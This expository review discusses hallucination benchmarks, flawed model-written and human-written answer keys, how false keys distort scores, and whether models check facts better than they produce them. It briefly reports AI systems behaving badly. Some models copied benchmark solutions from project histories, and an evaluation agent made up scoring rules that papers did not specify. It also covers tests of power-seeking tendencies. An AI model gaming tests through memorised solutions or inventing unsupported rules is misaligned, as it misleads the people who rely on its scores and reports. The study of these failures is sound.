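SimpleQA has become a poor guide to how often current models hallucinate, at least when they can search the web. GPT-5 with reasoning and web search reaches 95.1% accuracy on it, and about 3% of its items are thought to contain errors. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) cite these figures in *HALLUHARD* as a reason for building a harder test, with longer answers and more obscure subjects.

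HalluHard has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Language models wrote many of them. GPT-5-mini, for example, wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers. Half of these papers had more than 1,000 citations and half had between 5 and 30. Experts in each field reviewed the questions. After the tested model answers an opening question, a second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

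For law, research and medicine, a model judge checks the responses in several steps.

1. It extracts individual factual claims together with their citations. To save money, Fan and colleagues check five claims per response, from 100 conversations in each field.
2. It searches the web for evidence on each claim, up to five times, and stops early if it has enough.
3. It opens the most promising web pages and PDFs and selects the relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. An earlier checker called SAFE read only the snippets that a search engine returns, which may omit the sentence that matters.
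4. It decides whether the cited source exists and, separately, whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. If the judge cannot decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

The second check catches errors that are easy to miss. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that the benchmark's questions cover "time-sensitive knowledge", but the paper says the answers should not change over time.

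Programming responses rarely cite anything, so for these the judge reads the whole response and flags it if it installs or imports nonexistent software or calls a nonexistent function.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking just over 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with their joint verdict 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed and 87.9% of the time on whether it supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the support verdicts, so the judge is not far behind a person on a difficult task. However, all of the claims came from the research questions, and 12% disagreement could shift a measured hallucination rate by several points if most of the mistakes go in one direction.

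Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged a hallucination rate of 60.0% across the four fields, and GPT-5.2 with reasoning averaged 53.8%. With web search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures show where models stood at the start of 2026.

The averages don't show how much the effect of web search varied by domain. Search cut Opus 4.5's hallucination rate on medical guidelines from 85.6% to 29.2%, but its rate on programming rose slightly, from 25.7% to 29.0%. For GPT-5.2, search made almost no difference on legal cases (33.5% without it and 35.6% with it). On research questions, where Fan and colleagues report the two checks separately, search nearly eliminated failures on one check but left many on the other.

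| Research questions | Source does not check out | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

One possible cause is that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open from their search results, so they could find a paper but not read it. Claude also cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often, which may explain why Claude's claims held up better.

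Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first response reappeared in later turns of the conversation. Hallucination rates rose from turn to turn in the fields that required citations. They fell in programming, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about real but obscure artworks and papers, and the same questions about ones they had made up. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and hallucinate on the obscure ones. The researchers suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, so a guess might be right, while invented items leave none. This fits the account of rare facts in the pretraining theorems, though the experiment had only 50 questions per category and did not vary how the answers were scored.

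### AA-Omniscience and Full Fact

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that penalizes wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The main score runs from −100 to 100. Correct answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and abstentions leave it unchanged. A score of zero means as many wrong answers as right ones, which corresponds to L = 1.

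When the test was released in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that frontier models scored slightly above zero. Version 1.1, released in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Even so, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a hallucination rate, which measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it does not have the right one. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. In April 2026, the lowest rate listed was 17%. Changes to the question set probably explain little of that fall, because questions that every model answers correctly are not counted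 in the rate.

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact took the perspective of ordinary users and asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks, on subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff marked the responses by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many responses were accurate, and none repeated the central piece of misinformation associated with the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots gave outdated rules as current, or described the rules of one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. In a handful of cases the answers were plainly inconsistent, which a test that asks each question only once would miss.

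### Why the rates cannot be compared

A 4% hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience and a 30% rate on HalluHard have different denominators, so the gap between them does not show that hallucination has fallen by a factor of seven or that one model is seven times as reliable as another.

| Rate | What counts as a failure | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA error rate | A wrong answer | All questions |
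| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | A wrong answer | Responses that are not correct |
| HalluHard: law, research, medicine | A claim with a missing or unsupportive source | Claims checked |
| HalluHard: programming | A response with at least one invented package or function | All responses |

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 30. SimpleQA's method gives an error rate of 10%. AA-Omniscience's method divides the 10 wrong answers by the 40 questions the model did not answer correctly, which gives a hallucination rate of 25%. HalluHard's method would give another figure, because it counts a true statement as a hallucination if the cited source does not support it. The rate per response also depends on length. If 30% of claims fail and the failures are independent, a response with five claims has an 83% chance of containing at least one failed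 claim.

The evaluations differ in their questions as much as in their arithmetic. Fan and colleagues looked for obscure material and Artificial Analysis removed easy questions, so neither rate estimates how often a model misleads a typical user. Full Fact chose questions closer to everyday use, but 22 questions about British public life are too few to give a general rate, and several of its criteria cover faults other than false statements.

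### Whether better models will remove the problem

Comparisons within one test are safer, and they give some support to the view that hallucination will disappear as models improve. On HalluHard without web search, the hallucination rate is 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for the full GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2. But more reasoning does not reliably help. Opus 4.5's rate on legal cases was nearly the same at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary one across the four fields.

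AA-Omniscience allows a more exact test, because the share of all questions that a model gets wrong is

(1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate.

The first factor shrinks as a model learns more, and the second shrinks as it learns to abstain. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. With a net score of 46, it must be wrong on about 22% of questions, so its hallucination rate is about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it is right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. Fable is therefore more accurate than Carbon but gives more than four times as many wrong answers. At its current hallucination rate, Fable would need an accuracy of about 93% to give as few wrong answers as Carbon.

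Caution also has a drawback. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate but is not among the top three on the net score, so it answers at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that accuracy alone will be enough: accuracy on realistic questions will stay below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or depend on unavailable information, so no model could answer them. They also point out that recognising its limits can sometimes be easier for a small model. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with some ability has to assess whether it is enough to answer the question.

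The figures therefore support a weaker version of the claim. Newer models hallucinate less on the same tests, and the lowest hallucination rates have fallen quickly within a year. But much of the difference between today's leading models comes from how often they abstain. Developers can change that without making a model more knowledgeable, but accuracy scoring gives them no reason to.

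## What goes wrong in generated evaluation sets

A test can only compare responses with its answer key, however it scores them, and language models have been writing answer keys for several years. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023), an early large-scale attempt, used language models to generate 154 datasets for testing how other models behave. Some contained simple yes-or-no questions, while others took several rounds of generation and filtering. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90–100% of the labels, in some cases more often than they did for comparable human-written datasets.

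Using the datasets, Perez and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat back the answer a user seemed to prefer. They concluded that the generated evaluations were of high quality.

### A second look at the same questions

Researchers who audited part of this collection in 2024 were less impressed. They examined about 24,500 multiple-choice questions in 16 categories, many of them about tendencies that would be worrying in a powerful AI system, such as a desire for power or wealth. People had written roughly a third of the questions and a language model had written the rest, so the auditors could compare the two groups.

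These questions have no right answer in the usual sense. One asks whether the model thinks it will ever be advanced enough to check its own code without people double-checking it. The answer key marks one of the two options, "Of course, let's start doing that today", as power-seeking. A model's score is the share of questions on which it picks the marked option.

The auditors found several kinds of defect in the model-written questions:

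- In the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories, the whole answer key was the wrong way round, so the cautious option counted as the worrying one.
- A few answer choices contained hints about how they would score, such as "(CORRECT)" or "(DON'T PICK THIS)".
- Some items had answer choices but no question, and others ran several questions together.
- Some questions appeared more than ten times, which gave extra weight to one response.

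The auditors also ran models on both groups of questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, chose the power-seeking option on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. That was the largest gap. Across the categories, the gap averaged 23 percentage points for Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5.

The inverted key may explain much of the largest gap. Inverting the key on a two-option question turns a rate of 12% into 88%. If the auditors measured the 88% before correcting the key, Haiku actually chose the power-seeking option on 12% of the model-written questions, and the gap would be 13 points in the opposite direction. The generator's age may also have mattered, since it was an internal Anthropic model from 2022. The average gap fell to 2–3 points when the auditors had a newer model rewrite the questions and steered it towards the topics that people had chosen.

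Such defects could affect many other tests. The auditors estimate that about 45% of the AI safety benchmarks in one public database contain model-written items.

### How both reports can be true

The crowdworkers judged questions one at a time, so they could tell whether a question was relevant and whether its label looked right, but not whether the dataset contained ten more copies of it. They also couldn't tell that the model-written questions as a group get different responses from the human-written ones, because seeing that requires running a model on both.

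The auditors had trouble telling human-written and model-written questions apart when they read random examples, but a simple classifier, using numerical summaries of each question's meaning, separated the two groups in the power-seeking category with 99% accuracy. Every human-written item, but no model-written item, also ended with the word "Answer:". Small formatting differences like this can alter a model's response even if the meaning stays the same.

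A large dataset can also contain many bad items even when crowdworkers agree with most of its labels. Models wrote about 16,000 of the audited questions. If crowdworkers would have disagreed with 5% of the labels, a rate well within the range Perez and colleagues reported, about 800 questions would have had doubtful labels.

The inverted keys are harder to reconcile with 90% agreement, because a worker checking those categories should have disagreed with nearly every label. Perhaps the keys were inverted after the check, for instance when someone converted the files for release. This is a guess, but any check done before items reach their final form will miss errors introduced later.

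The two groups of researchers disagree less than it seems about the quality of individual questions. The auditors had a model judge from a different developer rate every question from 1 to 10. The model-written questions averaged 8.1, compared with 7.2 for the human-written ones and 7.5 for examples by Anthropic's own researchers. The auditors spot-checked these ratings but did not validate them against a hand-labelled set, so the ranking is weak evidence. It does suggest that a dataset can have serious faults as a whole even when its individual questions are well written.

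### Unchecked translations and invented scoring rules

Generators have improved greatly since 2022, but people still publish their output without checking it. This is a particular risk for small languages, because hand-written tests are expensive and few researchers can read the generated ones. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 tests used to evaluate models in Icelandic. Three annotators with a background in Icelandic linguistics labelled a sample from each test as valid, flawed or severely flawed. "Severely flawed" covered wrong answers and very poor translations.

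The worst results came from unchecked machine translations of English tests. None of the 250 items sampled from the Icelandic version of HellaSwag, a common-sense test, was valid. Fewer than 10% of the items sampled from the Icelandic version of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, were valid, although that sample had only 28 items.

Other items contain errors similar to the false premises discussed earlier. A language model wrote MultiWikiQA-IS from Wikipedia articles, and fewer than half of the items sampled from it were valid. One question asks which married couple had a son named Sigurjón Nordal. The source article is about the philosopher Salvör Nordal and mentions no Sigurjón, but the answer key lists Salvör's parents.

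The IcelandicQA dataset also consists of questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia, but people checked and corrected them. Ingimundarson and colleagues found it much better, though it still contained errors. A different model wrote each dataset, so the manual check may not explain the whole difference.

How a generator is used can matter as much as which one is chosen. Two organisations used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to translate the same American school science questions into Icelandic. Annotators rated 37% of the sampled items severely flawed in one translation and 7% in the other. The worse translation includes a question that consists only of the Icelandic word for "gases", repeated 399 times. The better one also has problems, because it gives most people Icelandic names. A question about Louis Pasteur's work on milk calls him "Louis Guðmundsson".

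The annotators knew which tests were machine-made, and this could have biased them. They also agreed poorly with each other on some tests. Their labels mix language errors with factual ones, and a capable model may still answer a clumsily translated question correctly. The generators date from 2024 or earlier. The percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a current model would write a wrong answer key in English.

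A wrong scoring rule can invalidate a whole test, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one item. Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *AGC-Bench*, wanted to run dozens of published creativity tests under one system. They built an agent, a language model that carries out a task over many steps, to read each paper and write the program that would run and score its test. In a review of 155 completed attempts, the most common failure was what they call "hallucinated evaluation logic", in which the agent made up a scoring rule because the original paper did not specify precisely how to score a response.

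The source did not contain the answer, as with the unknown birthday. Less often, the agent paraphrased a test's instructions when it should have copied them, or reversed the direction of the task. Beaty and colleagues rank these failures without giving rates. They found the failures in drafts that people still had to approve. In response, they made the agent cite a file or a section of the paper for every scoring function.

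Faulty scoring code can be hard to notice because it still returns a number. Beaty and colleagues found such code in 23 of the 35 programs that read ratings from model judges' replies. It recorded a zero when it could not find a rating, or picked up an unrelated number from the reply. These errors had corrupted only 0.32% of the ratings, but a zero recorded by mistake looks the same as a zero given for a terrible poem.

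### Errors in human-written tests

Several of the best-known human-written tests have also turned out to contain many errors, so these failures are not an argument for going back to human authors.

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very difficult academic questions written by subject experts. For *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts re-examine every item with help from language models. They accepted 668 items as they were, revised 1,143, and could not settle the remaining 689.

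The 73% figure overstates the error rate, because in some of the revised items only the rationale was faulty, which does not affect the score. Many of the unsettled items may also be sound, since the reviewers did not attempt repairs in subjects where they had no reliable way to resolve a dispute. But most of the answers that did need correction were simply wrong. For example, one answer key attributed a paralysis of the eye muscles to damage in the reticular formation, when the correct location was the midbrain.

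Some corrections are themselves debatable. In speculative decoding, one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each piece. One test question was how often the second model would accept if both were the same model. The original answer was slightly less than always, because different hardware operations produce small numerical differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly always, which is right in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer. The real fault may be that the question was unclear about whether it meant theory or practice.

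The next table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly before and after the revision. The last two columns cover only items with a revised question or answer.

| Model | All items, original | All items, corrected | Revised items, original | Revised items, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
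| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

After the corrections, every model gained between 8 and 12 percentage points overall. Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained no more than its rivals. The errors had also made the models look more overconfident than they were, because some confident, correct answers were marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration error on the revised items fell from 63 to 28.

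FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, some at research level, that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark, announced on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports a higher final count of 42% of the original set, with 135 problems fixed and 12 dropped in the corrected version released that June.

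SWE-bench Verified has 500 programming tasks from real software projects, each of which asks a model to fix a reported bug. Three experts independently reviewed every task before release. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a new audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

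In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the test cases required details that a correct fix did not need. One task is to improve a program that draws diagrams of code, and its test cases require a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task. A correct solution with a differently named function would fail. In another 18.8%, the test cases checked for features that the task had not mentioned. The audit covered tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% found to be faulty is not an estimate for the whole test. But the faulty tasks number about 82, which is 16% of the full 500 even if every other task is sound.

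OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Software agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and engineers found 249 in a separate review. An independent audit of the whole set, described in the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

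The faults in SWE-bench Pro can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Some test cases check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the test. Some of these passes may be due to weak test cases and others to memorization. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models had also copied solutions from the projects' version histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

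### Human authorship as the gold standard

These audits make it hard to defend the common practice of judging generated questions by how closely they resemble human-written ones. The human writers had relevant expertise, and experts reviewed both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified before anyone used them, yet many errors survived.

The audits do not show that models write better answer keys than people. Auditors tend to choose tests that are famous, very difficult, or already suspicious, so the error rates they find are probably higher than those of ordinary human-written questions. Programmers also wrote the SWE-bench test cases to check one particular change to their own software, not to recognise every correct solution. A fair comparison would have people and a model write questions on the same subjects at the same difficulty, and then have the same experts check both sets without knowing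 which was which.

The Icelandic study found no severely flawed items in its sample from WinoGrande, a commonsense test that people had translated and adapted. That supports the view that competent human work is better than unchecked machine output. But the label "human-made" can be wrong. The paper introducing Belebele, a reading test, states that fluent experts translated it without machine translation. Yet in one Icelandic item where the correct answer is the country Turkey, the translation gives the word for the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators did use machine translation.

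Who wrote a test therefore seems less informative than whether, and how thoroughly, a qualified person has checked the answer key against something outside the test. So a human-written set also cannot settle whether a generated one is sound. Haiku scored 25% on one group of questions and 88% on the other. This showed that at least one group was not measuring what it was meant to, but it did not show which one.

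### How false keys change a score

Three quantities determine how false keys affect a score on questions with one correct answer. Let f be the share of items with a false key, and let a be the share of sound items that the model answers correctly. Let m be the share of false-key items on which the model gives the same wrong answer as the key. Then

score = (1 − f)a + fm.

If 10% of the answer keys are false, a perfect model scores 90%, because its true answers never match a false key. A model that gets 92% of the correctly keyed items right and reproduces every false key scores 0.9 × 92% + 10% = 92.8%. It outscores the perfect model, although only 82.8% of its answers are true.

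The table adds a third model, which answers 92% of both kinds of item correctly. Its correct answers can't match a false key, and for simplicity we assume that its wrong answers don't either. The right-hand columns use the running example, in which 200 of the 1,000 keys are false.

| Model | True answers, 10% false keys | Score, 10% false keys | True answers, 20% false keys | Score, 20% false keys |
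|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Right on 92% of sound items, reproduces every false key | 82.8% | 92.8% | 73.6% | 93.6% |
| Right on 92% of all items, matches no false key | 92% | 82.8% | 92% | 73.6% |

A model that reproduces false answer keys scores higher as the share of false keys grows. If 20% of the keys are false, a model that reproduces all of them outscores a perfect model when it answers more than 75% of the remaining items correctly.

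Reproducing every false key is an extreme case, and the generator itself is the model most likely to do it. Its m should be high for errors it makes consistently and low for arbitrary guesses, like those at Adam Kalai's birthday. Other models that learned from similar text may share the consistent errors. None of the audits above measured m for a generator or closely related models.

A model can also match a faulty answer key because it has seen the key before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called "edit_only" that the task does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned the parameter and correctly linked it to a particular release of the software, which suggests that it had learned about the change in training. A more capable programmer without that knowledge would have failed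 the tests.

### Whether the errors average out

Ingimundarson and colleagues consider a test with the same proportions as the running example, 80% valid items and 20% severely flawed ones. They object that even if such a test still separates strong models from weak ones, developers may train towards it and make their models worse. They leave the effect on rankings to future research.

Making a test longer reduces the effect of luck on a model's score, but not the effect of errors in the answer key if their share stays the same. If 10% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 90% whether the test has 100 questions or 100,000. This matters whenever people use the score itself, for example to decide whether a model has reached a level of ability that calls for extra safeguards.

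Rankings are more robust. The difference between the scores of two models is

(1 − f)(a₁ − a₂) + f(m₁ − m₂).

If both models match false keys equally often, the last term disappears, and the false keys shrink the gap between the models but cannot reverse their order. On Humanity's Last Exam, no model overtook another on the full set after the corrections, though the tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max broke. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an agency's blog post, also describes the FrontierMath rankings as broadly intact. The objection therefore reasonably describes what happened to these two human-written tests.

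The gaps between models did change, however. Gemini 3 Pro led DeepSeek-V3.2 by 15.5 points on the original exam and by 11.8 on the corrected one, so the errors had inflated its lead by nearly a third. On the revised items alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

Audits of this kind are also likely to miss the errors that disturb rankings most. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified tasks that a model had often failed. Zhai and colleagues had experts screen every item, but they also used systematic failure by strong models to flag items for another look. These methods are good at finding answer keys that differ from models' answers. When many models reproduce a false key, the question looks easy, so a reviewer is less likely to recheck it.

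False keys affect two-option questions differently, because a model that rejects the true answer automatically picks the false key. If a fraction f of the keys are false and a model has the same accuracy a on items with true and false keys, its score is (1 − f)a + f(1 − a). The gap between two such models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2f. With 20% false keys, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6. With half the keys false, the test cannot separate the models, and with a fully inverted key, as in the audited power-seeking questions, the ranking is reversed.

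Rankings also become less reliable as scores approach the maximum possible on the sound items. If the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified are impossible without luck or prior knowledge, a perfect programmer with neither would score about 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9% by the time of OpenAI's audit, after rising only six points in half a year. At that level, much of the remaining difference between models could come from prior exposure to the hidden requirements.

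A modest difference in how often models share the generator's mistakes would be enough to change their ranking on the 1,000 generated questions. Suppose one model answers 90% of the 800 sound questions correctly and another answers 88%, a difference of 16 questions. The weaker model scores higher overall if it matches at least 17 more of the 200 false answer keys than the stronger one does.

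## Whether checking an output is easier than producing it

People often look for errors in answer keys by asking a language model to check them. The argument for doing this rests on two premises.

1. Checking an output is easier than producing it.
2. Language models share this advantage, so a model can recognise errors that it would itself make.
3. A model can therefore filter its own output, or another model's, and leave few errors behind.

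The generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model checks answers and how well it produces them. A model that checks better than it produces can't necessarily filter out its own errors reliably. Suppose the generator in the running example, whose keys are right 80% of the time, checks 1,000 of its keys and gives the right verdict on 90% of them. It could do this by accepting all 800 true keys and rejecting only 100 of the 200 false ones. The remaining set would have 100 false keys out of 900, or 11%. A useful filter has to judge well on the items that the generator got wrong, and those may be the hardest to check.

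### Calculations, facts and matters of taste

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, factual and aesthetic versions of the gap.

Solving a Sudoku puzzle may take a long search, but anyone can check a finished grid by confirming that it matches the given digits and that no row, column or box repeats one. No one has proved that such problems are harder to solve than to check, because that depends on the unproved conjecture that P does not equal NP, so Davidson and colleagues overstate the case when they call solving provably harder. Checking is still much easier in practice, though not for every calculation. The obvious way to check how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK is to count them again, which is the same work as producing the answer. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that sound checkers that require little computation exist only in formal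 domains such as mathematical proofs, running programs and the rules of games.

People often recognise a name that they could not recall, and models may likewise find "Is Paris the capital of France?" easier to answer than "What is the capital of France?" But unlike a finished Sudoku grid, the answer "Paris" contains no evidence that it is right. A checker without an outside source has to rely on memory, as the generator did. If neither has encountered Adam Kalai's birthday, both can only guess.

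Recognising good writing can be easier than producing it. A reader can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write anything like it, and models can likewise prefer a stronger model's writing to their own without being able to match it. This matters for tests of essays or creativity, but these have no agreed correct verdicts to compare the checker's against, so it is hard to establish how good the checker is.

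### Recognising a fact before recalling it

To find out when the factual advantage arises, Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, including one that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They trained models of two sizes from each of four open families (Gemma, Qwen, Phi and Llama) on text containing only statements, with ten differently worded sentences per fact. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure and, separately, to judge whether Hoibalbali was the cure. They also confirmed that the models had not started to accept Hoibalbali as a cure for real diseases such as malaria.

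The models consistently learned to check invented facts before they could produce them. For a time, a model could judge whether a fact was correct at well above chance, but could almost never state it correctly itself. More training usually closed this gap, although it persisted throughout in the smaller Phi model. When Davidson and colleagues then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while the ability to check them declined more slowly and levelled off.

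Finally, Davidson and colleagues replaced the answer in every training sentence with a new one and continued training. The models switched to the new answer and effectively stopped producing the old one, but when asked to check, they accepted both. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. They explain that the new text contained no statement that the old answer was false, and that real updates seldom contain one either.

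This last result is a problem for the argument because it shows a case where models are worse at checking an answer than at producing one. For example, if an answer key still names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, a model that would itself answer "Paris" might approve "Tokyo". Asking the model for its own answer and comparing that with the key would be a better test than asking whether the key is right.

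The models learned the invented facts from short, clear sentences after pretraining, so the amount of exposure a model needs to learn facts from ordinary text may be quite different.

### How much of the gap is guessing

A yes-or-no question is easy to guess, so Davidson and colleagues subtract what a trivial strategy would achieve. Let α be the share of proposed answers that are false. Their measure of useful verification is

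(1 − α) × share of true answers accepted + α × share of false answers rejected − max(α, 1 − α).

The last term is the score for always giving the more common verdict. In the running example α is 0.2, so a checker that accepts everything scores 0.8 before the subtraction and 0 after it.

This measure suits a user who wants correct verdicts, but it can undervalue a filter. A checker that accepts 80% of the true keys and rejects 80% of the false ones also scores zero, because the measure weights the loss of a good question as heavily as the acceptance of a false key. Yet filtering with that checker would leave 640 true keys and 40 false ones, which cuts the residual error from 20% to about 6%.

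Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. These subjects receive very different amounts of coverage. For each fact, they asked the model to produce the answer, to judge the true answer, and to judge an altered one. The altered index values were off by up to 2%, and the altered basketball scores by up to ten points.

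The table gives percentages averaged over the three subjects. The last column, added for comparison, is the checking accuracy of a hypothetical model that is always right about the facts it can produce and flips a coin on the rest. For GPT-5.4, that is 45 + 55/2, or about 73.

| Model | Produces the answer | Accepts true answers | Rejects false answers | Checking accuracy | Knowing or guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
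| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 82 | 64 | 73 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 30 | 71 | 54 | 63 | 65 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0 | 49 | 29 | 39 | 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 82 | 83 | 83 | 83 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62 | 89 | 75 | 82 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36 | 78 | 56 | 67 | 68 |

For five of the six models, the last two columns are nearly equal, so guessing alone would create about the same raw gap between producing and checking, which runs from 18 to 39 points. GPT-5.4 nano has the largest raw gap but is worse than chance at checking. Davidson and colleagues report that in smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, the gap widens but the useful part of the checking shrinks.

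The averages hide some real advantages. On basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 produced the right score half of the time. If it could check only the scores it could produce and guessed on the rest, its checking accuracy would be 75%. It accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones, an accuracy of 84%. The experiments with invented facts would predict this advantage in a middle range, where a model has seen enough to recognise a fact but not enough to recall it reliably. Older games mostly fell below that range, and recent share prices above it. Models never reached the point where they could reliably both produce and check lottery numbers.

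More reasoning did not make the models better at producing facts, and it made some of them more likely to accept an answer whether it was true or false. When Davidson and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini from low to medium, it accepted 91% of true answers instead of 71%, but rejected only 43% of false ones instead of 54%. This made it less useful for removing false keys. The models never declined to give a verdict, although several often declined to produce an answer they could not recall.

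The commercial models also showed traces of the multi-verse state. When asked whether a song held a certain place in the American pop chart in a given week, they were more likely to reject a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later. A false key that was true at a nearby date may therefore be especially hard for a model to catch.

### What a detector can learn from true statements

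In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether any automatic detector could work. They use the same kind of formal setting as the trade-off between accuracy and breadth, where the truth is an unknown set K from a known list of candidates. The detector sees the members of K one at a time, and every member eventually appears. It can also query which statements a model can produce. After each example, it declares whether the model can produce anything outside K. It succeeds "in the limit" if its verdicts are all correct from some point on.

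In their example, the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, and K is the even numbers. A model that produces only multiples of 4 never makes an error, but one that produces the multiples of 3 does, because some of them, such as 3 and 9, are not even. The detector should eventually clear the first model and flag the second.

Karbasi and colleagues prove that a hallucination detector exists exactly when some procedure could identify K, the set of valid outputs, from the examples. Given such a procedure, the detector can compare the model's outputs with K. To prove the converse, they run the detector on each candidate set as if it were a model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks a member of K, and the detector eventually flags candidates that contain anything outside K. With enough examples, the first candidate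 to pass both tests is K.

The paper presents the multiples as a case where detection is impossible, but this appears to be a mistake. The smallest multiple of any number is the number itself. If the true set is the even numbers, nothing smaller than 2 will appear, so once 2 has appeared, a detector that picks the multiples of the smallest number seen will settle on the right set. The list meets the paper's condition for identification, so the paper's own theorem implies that a detector exists.

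Detection fails for the list made up of {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus the set of all whole numbers. Suppose the tested model can produce every whole number, and an adversary chooses the examples. The adversary first shows the number 1 repeatedly. K might be just {1}, so a successful detector must eventually flag the model. The adversary then adds 2 and repeats 1 and 2 until the detector flags the model again, then adds 3, and so on. Every whole number eventually appears, so K is the set of all whole numbers, and the detector has wrongly flagged an error-free model infinitely many times.

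The difficulty disappears if the detector also sees false statements labelled as false. It eventually sees every possible statement with a true or false label, and it flags the model as soon as it sees a statement labelled false that the model can produce. This works for every countable list of candidates, meaning any list that one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on. For instance, if K is {1, 2, 3} and the model can also produce 4, the detector flags the model when 4 arrives labelled false.

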